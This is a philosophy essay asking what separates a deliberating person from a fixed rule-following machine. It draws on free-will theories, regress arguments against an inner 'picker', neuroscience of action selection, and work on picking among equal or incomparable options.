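# What distinguishes a deliberating agent from a fixed rule-follower: the "picker" problem in free will and machine agency

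## The question: a device that waits by rule and a person who decides to wait

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* minimally defines free will as the capacity unique to persons that lets them control their actions. Philosophers have long disputed what that capacity consists of. One way to examine the question is to compare a deliberating agent with a fixed rule-follower. Deliberation is working out what to do by considering several possible actions and the reasons for and against each, as someone might when deciding whether to take a job in another city. A fixed rule-follower is a system whose action follows from a rule that it cannot examine or change. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees is one, because it cannot check whether 18 is a sensible setting.

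Suppose an engineer builds a machine, the waiting device, to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later. Its rule is to take the later reward if that reward is at least 1.5 times the sooner one and at most seven days away, and otherwise to take the sooner one. Someone offers it 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in three days. The later reward is twice the sooner one and within the seven-day limit, so the device takes the 100 dollars.

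A person gets the same offer. She would like the 50 dollars tonight, but she doesn't need the money before the weekend, and she trusts whoever is paying. She thinks it over and, like the device, waits for the 100 dollars.

Anyone who saw only the results would record the same thing for the device and the person. Most of us would still want to say that the person chose to wait and the device just ran, but it is hard to explain what "chose" adds.

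### The idea of a picker

Many people's first answer is that the person has something inside her that does the choosing. It selects among options and motives that are already there, the wish for cash tonight and the wish for more money on Thursday. We can call this supposed faculty a picker. The word is not a settled technical term in philosophy, though the idea is old and has gone by other names. George Ainslie, a behavioural scientist who studies how people choose between sooner and later rewards, writes in *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction* that in many depictions since Descartes, the will resembles a canoeist steering through rapids: the forces around it are much stronger than it is, but it is made of different stuff.

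The closest thing to a picker in the philosophical tradition is probably the will as Thomas Aquinas and other medieval writers conceived it. In their model, a free agent has an intellect, which presents options as good in some respect, and a will, which is drawn to what is good and can move the body. The match is loose because this will is not wholly independent of the reasons it receives. It cannot pursue an option unless the intellect presents it as good in some way. More recently, Steven Byrnes describes a similar concept in *The Active Self*, "the decider of decisions", which he places in most people's intuitive picture of their own minds. His claim is about how people picture themselves, and it leaves open whether anything in the head matches that picture.

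"Picking" has a technical sense that differs from what "picker" means here. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, uses it for selecting when one's reasons favour neither option, as a shopper does in front of a row of soup cans. Picking in this sense is an act that people plainly perform, whereas a picker is a faculty that they may or may not have.

The rival answer is that no such faculty exists or is needed, and that "free will" is shorthand for people's abilities to plan, respond to reasons, and stand back from a motive and disown it. On this view, the person differs from the waiting device because she has these abilities and it does not, and no separate component does the choosing.

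The waiting device contains a selecting step. An engineer could open the casing and point to the circuit where two offers go in and one comes out. Ainslie thinks no one could find such a part in a person. Our motives compete, he writes on his website, Picoeconomics, and "We don't stand above this competition and choose; we are this competition." If he is right, the usual contrast is reversed, because the machine has an identifiable selector and the human being has none.

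A defender of the picker will reply that the device's circuit is not a picker, because the rule and the offer leave nothing for it to select. This reply is fair, and it implies that the person's picker must settle something that her options and motives leave open. It is then hard to say what the picker could base its choice on, other than another motive.

### Determinism, and why it does not separate the two

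The phrase "leave nothing to select" suggests a quick way to distinguish the two, which is that the device's action was fixed in advance and the person's was not. This distinction raises the question of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, if determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that a man named Ted will one day get up from a football game and fetch a beer from the fridge.

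Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism and with predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, whereas under determinism what people do helps bring about later events. Determinism also doesn't guarantee predictability, because even if the laws fix every event, small differences in the starting conditions might grow too fast, or the calculation might be too large, for any creature living in that world to predict what will happen.

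Determinism is a thesis about the whole world. If it is true, it applies equally to Ted, the waiting device and the person, so it cannot distinguish the person from the device. Nor would it help much by itself if determinism were false. Suppose the engineer connected the device to a lump of radium, so that a random emission occasionally flipped the result. If such emissions are undetermined, some of the device's selections would be too, but nobody would consider it a better chooser.

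Determinism does divide theories of free will. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held an older form of it, in which freedom is the ability to do what one wants, unhindered. The person wants the 100 dollars and nobody prevents her from waiting for it, so she waits freely, whatever caused her to want it. A prisoner in chains who wants to leave is not free to do so. This account is too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes a person who hallucinates during a psychosis. She may do exactly what she wants, and nothing may hinder her, but she hardly acts of her own free will. Later compatibilists have therefore looked for further abilities that a free agent must have.

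Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, is the view that free will exists and requires that some choices are not determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the example of Elena, who is considering two actions and sees stronger reasons for one of them. She decides on that one, but until she decides there remains a chance that she will not. Hard determinists, as Pereboom describes them in *Free Will*, agree with libertarians that free will and determinism are incompatible, but they hold that determinism is true and conclude that we have no free will.

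Libertarians face an objection from luck. If Elena could have decided the other way, there is a possible world, identical to ours up to the moment she decides, in which she does. Nothing about her before that moment explains the difference between the two worlds, so the difference looks like chance, and chance is a poor basis for holding anyone responsible. Some libertarians reply that something about her does explain it, and the dispute remains unresolved.

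Being a libertarian is different from believing in a picker. On the simplest libertarian theories, Elena's recognition of her reasons causes her decision without making it inevitable, and there is no extra chooser. Someone could also believe in an inner picker and think that its choices are determined.

Derk Pereboom defines deliberation as an active mental process that aims at figuring out what to do from among mutually incompatible alternatives. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* adopts this definition, which allows for weighing reasons but does not require it. Deliberating is different from predicting. A friend may know the person well enough to be sure that she will wait, but the person still has to decide, and her decision is supposed to explain what she then does.

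*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* reports rare agreement in this field that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in one's own freedom. Philosophers disagree, however, about the content of that belief. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet took it to be a belief that one's choice is undetermined. Daniel Dennett and Tomis Kapitan require much less, only that the deliberator not yet know which option she will take. The weaker reading seems enough for the case of the 100 dollars, because the person can treat both offers as open while she thinks without holding any view about physics. The waiting device needs neither kind of belief to run its comparison.

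### Same output, different systems

We can learn very little about two systems from one matching result. A stopped clock, for example, shows the same time as a working one twice a day. If the person and the device differ in a way that matters, the difference must be in what each would do in other cases, how the action comes about, or how each came to be the way it is.

The easiest difference to check is how the device and the person respond to other cases. If the device is offered 50 dollars now or 1,000 dollars in eight days, it takes the 50, because eight days exceeds its seven-day limit. Most people would wait the extra day. If both are told that the payer will be bankrupt by tomorrow, the person takes the 50 now, but the device still chooses the later 100, because its rule has inputs only for amounts and days. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, in which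 a woman called Allison decides to walk her dog without knowing that there is a blizzard outside. She would have decided otherwise had she known, and this counts in her favour even if she never finds out.

A useful comparison keeps each system as it is and changes the situation it faces. Earlier compatibilists instead varied what the person wanted, arguing that she could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. Critics answered with cases like that of Danielle, whose psychological condition makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, so the test implies that she was able to, even though she could not have wanted to. By the same test, the waiting device could have taken the 50 dollars, because it would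 have done so if its rule had been different.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process inputs into outputs differently. By intelligence, he means having any thought or reason. In a reading for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he makes the related point that the same bodily movement is throwing if it has one mental cause, but might be a dance to get the ants off if it has another.

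In the example, suppose the engineer replaces the two-part rule with an enormous table that covers every offer and circumstance the person could ever meet, including the bankruptcy and the eight-day offer. Each entry is copied from what she would do. No test of behaviour can now tell the two apart, even though the machine only looks up an entry while she thinks about her week. Anyone who believes that she deliberates and the machine does not must therefore locate the difference in how the action comes about.

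Michael Dummett held that a robot which behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language has as good a claim as a human speaker to knowing what the words mean, however differently it works. Block partly agrees. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds turned out to work quite differently from ours. So an unfamiliar mechanism is not a defect in itself, and anyone who appeals to the mechanism must explain which features matter and why. The lookup table is a persuasive case because all the work was done when it was filled in, so it does very little when the offer arrives.

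The remaining question is how each system came to be as it is. An engineer chose the figure of 1.5, and the device had no part in the choice. Suppose somebody brainwashes Allison during a nap so that she wakes up wanting to walk the dog. Nothing stops her and she does what she wants, but it seems wrong to call her walk a free action. The reason may be how she acquired the desire, or it may be the condition the brainwashing left her in. On one account, she is unfree because she would head for the door even after seeing the blizzard on television, so her history matters only because it affects what she would do in other cases. But a subtler manipulator could leave her able to change her mind on hearing the forecast. People who still think her unfree must then hold that the past matters in its own right, and they have to explain why the person's patience, which she may owe to parents she did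 not choose, is more compatible with freedom than the engineer's 1.5.

### Three properties of a free choice

Whatever distinguishes the person from the device should help explain why some choices seem free to us. Ainslie draws on Ishtiyaque Haji's survey of the philosophical literature and reduces the properties that writers have required of free will to unpredictability, initiative and moral responsibility.

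By unpredictability, Ainslie means that nobody, including the chooser, can be sure of the choice even if they know all the incentives that bear on it. William James, for example, told a lecture audience that he might walk home by either Oxford Street or Divinity Avenue. The waiting device is not unpredictable in this sense, at least to anyone who has read its rule. But unpredictability is not enough, because a choice that came out like a random number would feel to the person like something that had happened to her rather than something she had made. It may not be strictly necessary either, since Ainslie allows that people experience plenty of behaviour as free even though it is quite predictable in practice.

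Initiative is the harder property to define. Ainslie describes a free choice as one in which the person adds something beyond identifying and summing the existing incentives. The waiting device adds nothing; it takes in amounts and days and outputs an option. Ainslie calls such a system a "throughput" and asks what keeps a human being from being one too, only with more inputs. One answer would be a picker. Ainslie does without one and instead points to how people's predictions about their future choices feed back into the present choice, a process he takes to be fully determined.

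People care about this dispute largely because it bears on moral responsibility. Nobody blames a falling branch for breaking a car window, even though the branch caused the damage. If the waiting device cost its owner money, the owner would complain to the engineer. But the person answers for her own choice, and if she waited after promising to bring home 50 dollars tonight, her family could reasonably be annoyed with her. Most philosophers think this kind of responsibility requires free will, but John Martin Fischer disagrees. He holds that determinism would rule out the control that free will needs but leave a weaker kind, which is enough for praise and blame. If he is right, the person could be answerable for waiting even if the state of the world before her birth had settled that she would.

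## Whether there is an inner chooser, and what it would choose by

If there is a picker, it takes in the offer and the person's competing wishes and produces the choice to wait. There seem to be only three ways it could do this.

### A dilemma for the picker

1. The picker receives the person's options and motives and returns one of the options.
2. It may do so by a rule, such as "return the option with the strongest motive behind it". In that case it is a rule-follower, and anyone who knows the motives and the rule can explain the result without mentioning a picker.
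3. It may do so by nothing at all, so that exactly the same motives, in exactly the same picker, could have produced either option. In that case it is a matter of chance that she waits.
4. Or it may first choose how to choose, for instance by deciding how much her wish for cash tonight should count. That is another choice, something has to make it, and whatever makes it is a second picker that faces the same three possibilities.

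A rule, in this broad sense, could be any dependable way of getting from reasons to action. It could take account of a payer's bankruptcy, and the person could revise it when it serves her badly. Many compatibilists think people work this way, so someone can accept the whole dilemma and still believe that she chooses freely.

Several natural scientists have also defended a role for chance. According to Ainslie, the physiologist John Eccles proposed in 1994 that an undetermined, spiritual self acts on the brain through a single well-placed neuron. This self is about as literal a picker as anyone has proposed. The physicist Henry Stapp suggested that a chaotic brain might amplify the effects of a few calcium ions. Ainslie objects that a stray particle gives us only happenstance. If something steers the particle towards responsible choices, that something is the chooser we wanted to explain,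 and we have only moved it to a smaller scale.

James Garson suggested chaotic feedback instead, in which one output of the choosing process can knock the next onto a quite different course. This might explain why people cannot read off their own choices in advance. But pendulums and weather systems can be chaotic as well, as Sappington pointed out, and nobody credits them with free will. (Ties are a special case: when someone's reasons favour neither option, as with the idle hand movements in Benjamin Libet's experiments, a random selection may be all she needs.)

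John Locke raised the regress of choosers in the chapter on power in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He took the will to be the mind's power to prefer one action to another, and freedom to be a different power, that of acting or not acting as one prefers. Powers belong to agents, not to other powers, so Locke thought it as senseless to ask whether the will is free as to ask whether someone's sleep is swift or his virtue square. He suspected that talk of "faculties" had misled people into imagining several little agents inside us. If we treat the will as a thing that gives orders, he argued, we could just as well posit a dancing faculty that dances. He also argued that anyone who asks whether a man is free to will what he wills has to suppose an endless series of wills, each determining the next.

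In the second edition of his Essay, Locke made our ability to hold off acting on a desire while we examine it a large part of his account of freedom. This ability belongs to the whole person, so it requires no inner chooser, but we can still ask what determines whether someone uses it on a given occasion.

Gilbert Ryle made the regress more precise in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued against the doctrine that an action is voluntary because an inner act of will, a volition, caused it. He asked whether a man's volition to pull a trigger is itself voluntary. If it is not, it is odd that it should make the pulling voluntary. If it is, then by the same doctrine an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on. Ryle added that nobody ever reports having performed a volition, which is strange if we perform them all day.

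Defenders of volitions, such as Hugh McCann, reply that willing is voluntary by its own nature and needs no further act to make it so. This stops the regress. But if an inner act can be voluntary in this way, it is unclear why pulling the trigger could not be too, and then there is much less reason to posit volitions. Related regresses threaten accounts that base freedom on desires about one's desires, and Galen Strawson used one to argue that no one is ultimately responsible for her own character.

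### The person as the cause

The idea that rules and chance are the only possibilities threatens libertarians most, and some of them reject it. According to the theory of agent causation, the person herself causes a free decision. Ordinary causes are events, such as a spark that causes a fire or a pang of hunger that causes a trip to the fridge. But when the person decides to wait, the agent-causal theorist thinks that she produces the decision herself, and that no event in her, such as her wish for more money growing stronger, produces it.

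Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), where he reserved the strict sense of "cause" for a being that has and exerts the power to bring something about. In "Human Freedom and the Self" (1964), Roderick Chisholm borrowed an example from Aristotle, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. Chisholm argued that the chain of events begins with something the man makes happen, probably in his brain, and that nothing causes him to do so. He accepted that, on this view, each of us has a power that some people would grant only to God.

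Timothy O'Connor tried to make the power seem less miraculous in *Persons and Causes* (2000) by arguing that it could emerge from a brain with the right organisation, roughly as other new properties might emerge from complicated arrangements of matter. On his view, a person exercises the power by directly causing an intention. Her reasons make some intentions more likely than others but don't cause them.

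The theory ends the regress, because she causes her decision without first deciding to cause it. It also avoids the little agents that Locke disliked, because the chooser is the whole woman, not a part of her. But C. D. Broad found the theory hard to understand. He argued that events happen at particular times, and a cause that was there all along cannot explain why its effect came when it did. The woman existed all afternoon, so her existence doesn't explain why she decided at five past six. An agent-causal theorist can answer that she could exercise the power only once she had the offer and her reasons in mind, which happened at a particular time. This answer only partly explains the timing of her decision.

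### Choices that form the chooser

Robert Kane, also a libertarian, tried to explain free will without a special kind of causation. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) he describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that she is making two efforts at once, one to choose each course, and that the conflict creates enough indeterminacy in her brain to leave open which effort will succeed.

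Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. To show that indeterminacy does not rule this out, Kane gives the example of an assassin who might miss because of an undetermined twitch. If the bullet hits, the assassin has killed his victim, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he might have missed.

Kane calls such struggles self-forming actions because they shape the character that later choices come from. They may be rare. The person with the 100-dollar offer may find waiting easy, and her character may fully determine that she waits. Kane would still count her choice as free if earlier struggles whose outcomes were open had helped make her patient.

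Peter van Inwagen's replay argument, in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), challenges both theories. He imagines Alice deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times. If her choice is undetermined, she will sometimes lie. Suppose the proportion of lies settles at about half. An onlooker who has watched several hundred replays would surely regard the outcome of the next one as a matter of chance, and the original decision was no different from the replays.

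Adding that Alice is the cause in every replay does not seem to change this, since she causes a lie in about half of them. Van Inwagen still believed that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, but he concluded that he did not understand how free will could exist.

O'Connor answers that a one-half chance that Alice will tell the truth does not mean that chance makes her tell it. The figure measures how strongly her reasons incline her, and her control in each replay consists in exercising her power. Kane answers that "luck" applies to things that happen to people against or apart from their efforts, whereas the businesswoman succeeds at something she was trying to do. He admits that the indeterminacy hinders each effort and leaves her with less control than she would otherwise have, but he thinks an open choice requires this.

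Derk Pereboom finds neither answer sufficient. He argues that in Kane's story, all the causes are in place before the decision and still leave it open, so the woman has no further part in settling it. He thinks agent causes would settle it, if they existed. But if the laws of physics gave the relevant events in a person's brain a one-in-two chance, the choices of freely acting agents would have to match those odds almost exactly over many decisions, which would be a wild coincidence.

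Libertarians have a good case that an undetermined choice can still be the person's own. They have a harder time explaining why she waited rather than taking the 50 dollars, when everything about her up to that moment was compatible with either. For O'Connor, "she did it" is a complete answer. Readers who think control requires a further explanation will still think her choice was a matter of luck, and no experiment so far bears on who is right.

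### Looking for a decision stage in the brain

Experiments do bear on the more modest question of whether a part of the brain does the selecting. Many psychologists and neuroscientists have assumed that people sense, then think, then act. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, Tom James argues that the brain has sensory and motor mechanisms, and circuits that connect them, but no neural process that corresponds to a separate stage of deciding.

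James points out that while someone decides what to order from a menu, she makes dozens of eye movements, each selecting one place to look out of many, and constantly makes small adjustments to her posture. Nobody supposes that an inner executive approves these. If sensorimotor loops can handle hundreds of selections in the time it takes to choose a meal, he sees no need for a "little man" to choose the meal. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he restates the old regress argument in anatomical terms, saying that a controller in the brain is a person inside the brain, who would need another person inside his own brain.

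James's model is a robot that Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure described in 1992. It has a few simple reflexes. It turns towards any target it detects, and if it hits something, it reverses and turns away. In an ordinary setting, the robot showed no particular tendency to follow walls. When the experimenters put the targets in small alcoves along the walls, it began to follow the walls, as though it had worked out a strategy for finding the targets. Its designers had not built in a map, a goal of following walls or a part that decides to do so.

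The robot proves that behaviour can look like the work of a decider when there is none, but it can't prove that human behaviour is like that. James also limits his argument to fairly simple choices, not ones that involve long reasoning or problem-solving, so it doesn't cover a person who spends an evening deciding whether to take a job in another city.

He also makes a bolder claim, that decisions never cause actions. He argues that activity in the nervous system causes both, much as stepping on a tack causes both the pain and the scream. Borrowing a comparison from Daniel Dennett, he likens a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which nobody can shift without moving some of the object. This claim rests more on his definition of decisions as private and non-physical than on any finding about the brain. Many philosophers who believe that everything is physical would say that the person's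 decision to wait is some of that neural activity, described at a higher level, and so causes her action as surely as the neurons do.

There is also some evidence of a stage between seeing and moving. Charlton and Goris (2024), in *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, recorded from prefrontal neurons in macaque monkeys that judged ambiguous images and flexibly reported their judgments. The activity first reflected the forming judgment about the image and only later the planned movement. The strength of the image and the monkey's expectations affected the judgment but not how the movement plan formed. The monkeys seem to have decided what they saw before deciding what to do. But the same prefrontal circuits took part in both, so the experiment is better evidence for a separate stage of deciding than for a separate decider.

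### The basal ganglia as a selector

The best candidate for a selector in the brain is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) starts from a problem that any animal or robot has to solve. Feeding, drinking and escaping need the same muscles, so an animal cannot do all three at once. Something has to quickly give one activity control of the muscles and keep the others from interfering. It should also stop an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty from switching between food and water after every mouthful.

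Engineers can solve this problem without a central part by letting every competing system inhibit every other. With n systems, this takes n(n-1) connections, compared with 2n if each system has one line to a central switch and one line back. For ten systems, that is 90 connections compared with 20, and adding an eleventh takes 20 new connections in the first design and two in the second. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that evolution arrived at the central switch.

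In their account, the basal ganglia work like brakes that are on by default. The output cells fire constantly and hold back the brain's movement centres. Each system that is ready to act sends a signal whose strength, or salience, reflects how urgent its action is. The basal ganglia release the brake on the system with the most salient signal and keep or tighten it on the rest. When experimenters used drugs to hold the brake off for part of a rat's movement system, the rat seemed unable to stop itself turning towards anything that touched its whiskers, and biting it if it could.

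Redgrave and colleagues expected much selection to occur throughout the brain without a central switch, and never claimed that the basal ganglia do all of it. More than two decades later, in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (2024), Coizet and Ambroggi describe a role for the basal ganglia in basic selection as widely accepted. How they do this is less settled. According to *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (2023), one theory is that one pathway promotes action while another holds it back, and a newer theory is that the first selects the desired action while the second suppresses competing actions.

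Dudman and Krakauer, in *The basal ganglia*, doubt that selection is the main function of this brain area, and propose that the basal ganglia control the vigour of movements, such as their speed and size. Some recordings lend support to a similar view. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, recorded from several brain regions while monkeys made choices based on changing evidence, to test whether deciding and moving are two modes of a single system.

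*Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on their results, describes the part of the basal ganglia they studied as mainly signalling urgency. Possible movements seem to compete in the motor areas of the cortex. The competition is weak at first, so several candidates can coexist, but it strengthens as urgency rises until one wins. On this reading, the basal ganglia speed up the choice but do not make it.

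Recordings from mice make the search for a single place look even harder. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports that twelve laboratories recorded from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice and found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) reports that once mice had learned their task, small groups of neurons in most brain areas were adding up the evidence.

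These results need careful interpretation, because activity that precedes a movement may reflect a selection made elsewhere, and a mouse responding to a visual pattern is very different from a woman thinking about her week. Still, they fit Ainslie's view that a person is the competition among her motives better than they fit the idea of a picker.

The dispute is unresolved, but the original model has held up unusually well as a research tool. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney look back on twenty years of work with a mathematical version of the model, which they call flawed from the start but useful. Researchers have also put the model into mobile robots, where smooth sequences of behaviour emerged as the urgency of each action rose and fell. Unlike the wall-following robot, these robots have a central selector, but someone who watched them all for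 an afternoon might well be unable to tell which kind was which.

Even if Redgrave and colleagues are entirely right, the structure they describe compares the strengths of its inputs and lets the strongest through. Hunger, danger and past learning have already set those strengths, and the structure does not evaluate whether they are as they should be. In terms of the dilemma, it selects by a rule. Someone who hoped to find the picker in anatomy would find a part much like the circuit in the waiting device, with more inputs and a better way of handling close calls.

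### Why people feel that they contain a decider

Even if the brain contains no picker, most people feel as if they have one. Steven Byrnes offers an explanation in *The Active Self*. He assumes that the cortex is always learning to predict what will happen next. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising. Television static stays unpredictable, but it doesn't matter, so people stop attending to it. A live mouse matters and also stays unpredictable. Byrnes thinks we come to treat this lasting surprise as a property of the mouse, an inner spark he calls "vitalistic force". He thinks we also see something as wanting an outcome when we can predict where its movements will lead but not the movements in detail, as when a man reaches for his coffee and drinks it.

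A toddler who has learned to see animals and people like this then notices something similar in her own mind. An attractive idea comes up, and plans for bringing it about follow. She can't predict the plans, although she can often tell what they are for. So she comes to picture an entity inside herself that wants things and makes them happen. Because its unpredictability seems to be part of its nature rather than a result of her not knowing how it works, she will find it very hard to believe that any mechanism lies behind it.

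People credit the inner decider with only some of what a brain does. Byrnes describes someone trying to quit smoking who knows there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. This takes planning, yet he would hardly say he exercised his free will to get it. Byrnes suggests that people attribute to the inner decider mainly the desires they are comfortable seeing themselves have, and experience the others as urges from outside it.

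He concludes that nothing in the brain corresponds to this decider, though the planning and wanting that people use it to explain are real. He supports this by noting how much people's pictures of the decider vary. Lucretius placed the ruling mind in the chest, and some people with dissociative identity disorder picture several deciders in themselves. Some meditators report that theirs has vanished, though they presumably still make everyday choices.

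Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, whom Ainslie discusses, reached a similar view in 2004 but attributed more of it to innate wiring, arguing that people are built to see a moral agent as an uncaused cause. Byrnes gives a larger role to learning and culture, which makes the variation easier to explain. His account is plausible but largely untested, and nobody has shown that children move from thinking about mice to thinking about themselves in the way he describes. Nor does it refute the belief in an inner decider, since people could have come to that belief for these reasons and still be right. But if he is even roughly correct, the feeling of having a picker is poor evidence for one, since we would have the feeling whether or not a picker existed.

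### What the selector does for the example

An engineer can point to the selector in the waiting device. If James is right, the person has no selector. If Redgrave and colleagues are right, she has one. But Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023) report in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* that the basal ganglia have the same basic organisation in all vertebrates. A trout would then have a selector too, and few people would say that a trout considers an offer as she does.

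So having a selector can't be what makes the person a more genuine chooser than the device. A better selector, with cleaner switching and a finer comparison of strengths, wouldn't help the device much, because it would still never receive news of the payer's bankruptcy.

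## Picking between options when reasons do not settle the matter

A selector that lets the strongest motive through gives no result when two motives are equally strong. If a picker contributes anything beyond the motives themselves, we should expect to see it in these ties, when a person's reasons favor neither option and she still ends up with one.

### Soup cans and a hungry donkey

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing. A shopper chooses when she takes one option because she prefers it to the other. She is in a picking situation when three conditions hold: she can't take both options, she is indifferent between them, and she would rather have either than neither. A row of identical soup cans meets all three if she needs exactly one can for dinner. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein thinks that life is full of such cases and that people may pick even in the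 voting booth.

The most famous example is Buridan's ass, a starving donkey that stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one bale rather than the other, so it stays where it is and dies. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) recounts an older version by the philosopher al-Ghazali, about a man choosing which of two equally tempting dates to eat. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a quality whose nature is to differentiate between two similar things, which is nearly a definition of a picker.

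Champagne also thinks that a separate faculty of picking may be the best explanation of why rational animals don't get stuck. He seems right to reject attempts to explain the tie away. One soup can may be a fraction of a gram heavier, but the shopper doesn't know this, and at some point she stops caring. Jon Elster suggests that something irrelevant to the options' value, such as one being easier to see, might draw a person to it. Champagne objects that this would turn picking into choosing. This is less convincing, because a ray of sunlight on the left-hand can could cause the shopper to reach for it without giving her any reason to prefer it.

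Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. He distinguishes it from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin. If an ordinary cause of this kind can get the donkey to the hay, then real donkeys' eating is not evidence of a special faculty.

### How a program breaks a tie

The waiting device's present rule always settles the choice between a sooner and a later reward. If the later reward is exactly 1.5 times the sooner one, the device takes the later reward, because the threshold is "at least" 1.5 times. But suppose two payers each offer it 100 dollars in three days, and it can accept only one. Both offers satisfy the rule, so the engineer has to add a line to the program to choose between them.

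She could have the device take whichever offer comes first in its list, just as Python's built-in `max` function returns the first of several equally large items. Or she could have the device draw a random number. An ordinary computer usually generates that number by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, so a device that picks "at random" may still be fully deterministic.

When the shopper reaches for a can, she may be doing little more than following a fixed rule. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. They behaved much like someone following the rule "take the last in the list", although they believed they had judged the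 stockings' quality.

The shopper does more than the program before she picks. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) describes three kinds of case in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought picking was rational. One is the row of identical cans. Another is a pair of identical-looking doors with a treasure behind one of them, where the outcomes differ enormously but nobody can tell which door hides the treasure. The last is booking a hotel. A traveller could find reasons to prefer one hotel, but she may decide that comparing them isn't worth an evening and just take one. She picks the hotel, but she has chosen, for a reason, to pick rather than compare.

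The traveller could also toss a coin, but then she has to decide which side stands for which hotel, and that choice is another tie. The engineer can make that assignment for the device in advance. The traveller has to pick at some point, though nothing suggests that her picking requires more than what the extra line in the program does.

### Options that are neither equal nor ranked

Few people would choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher the way they choose a can of soup. A program that scores every option would treat the two decisions alike, comparing the scores and breaking any tie. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) makes a similar point about rational choice theory, in which an agent aims to maximise some value. On that theory, no choice is difficult in principle, though the calculation may be hard.

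Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that two options need not be equal just because neither is better. Suppose a diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would have been better than the sorbet, so the original two were not equally good.

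One objection is that the diner may not have worked out which dessert she prefers. Chang answers that the diner has authority over how things taste to her right now. If one dollop of cream falls within her margin of error, we can add another and a pinch of cinnamon. This answer works better for desserts than for careers, since people are often badly wrong about how a career will suit them. Chang thinks we can still sometimes be certain enough for practical purposes that two careers are not equal and that neither is better.

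Chang calls this relation parity. Unlike equal options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. The tart pleasure of the sorbet is quite unlike the sweet pleasure of the pie, though the two are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Others, including John Broome, say that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that it would then be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard these choices are.

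If Chang is right about parity, tossing a coin is the proper way to choose between equally good options, but not to make a hard choice, where the options are on a par. A person facing a hard choice can instead commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the financial security of a legal career. Chang claims that by putting her will behind this feature, the person creates a new reason to become a lawyer, and may then have most reason to do so. She could also rationally drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, but drifting would not create a new reason.

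The person's commitment faces the same dilemma as the picker's choice. Existing reasons favour security no more than intellectual excitement, and any further reason should already have been weighed, so the commitment looks like a pick. Chang accuses Joseph Raz of double counting when he says that wanting a pear can make it rational to take the pear over an incomparable banana. She would reply that in her account the new reason comes from the will and did not exist before the commitment, so nobody has counted it twice. This defends the new reason against the charge of double counting, but it doesn't explain why the person made this commitment and not the other one.

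An engineer could build a device that does something similar. When two offers tie, it might pick one at random and then give a small permanent bonus to offers that share some feature of the winner, such as its payer. Someone watching it favour that payer might call it loyal, but most of us would deny that it had made a commitment. Commitment must therefore involve more than random selection followed by a stored preference. The missing part is probably that a person understands what she has taken on and continues to stand behind it, but neither helps explain how she broke the tie.

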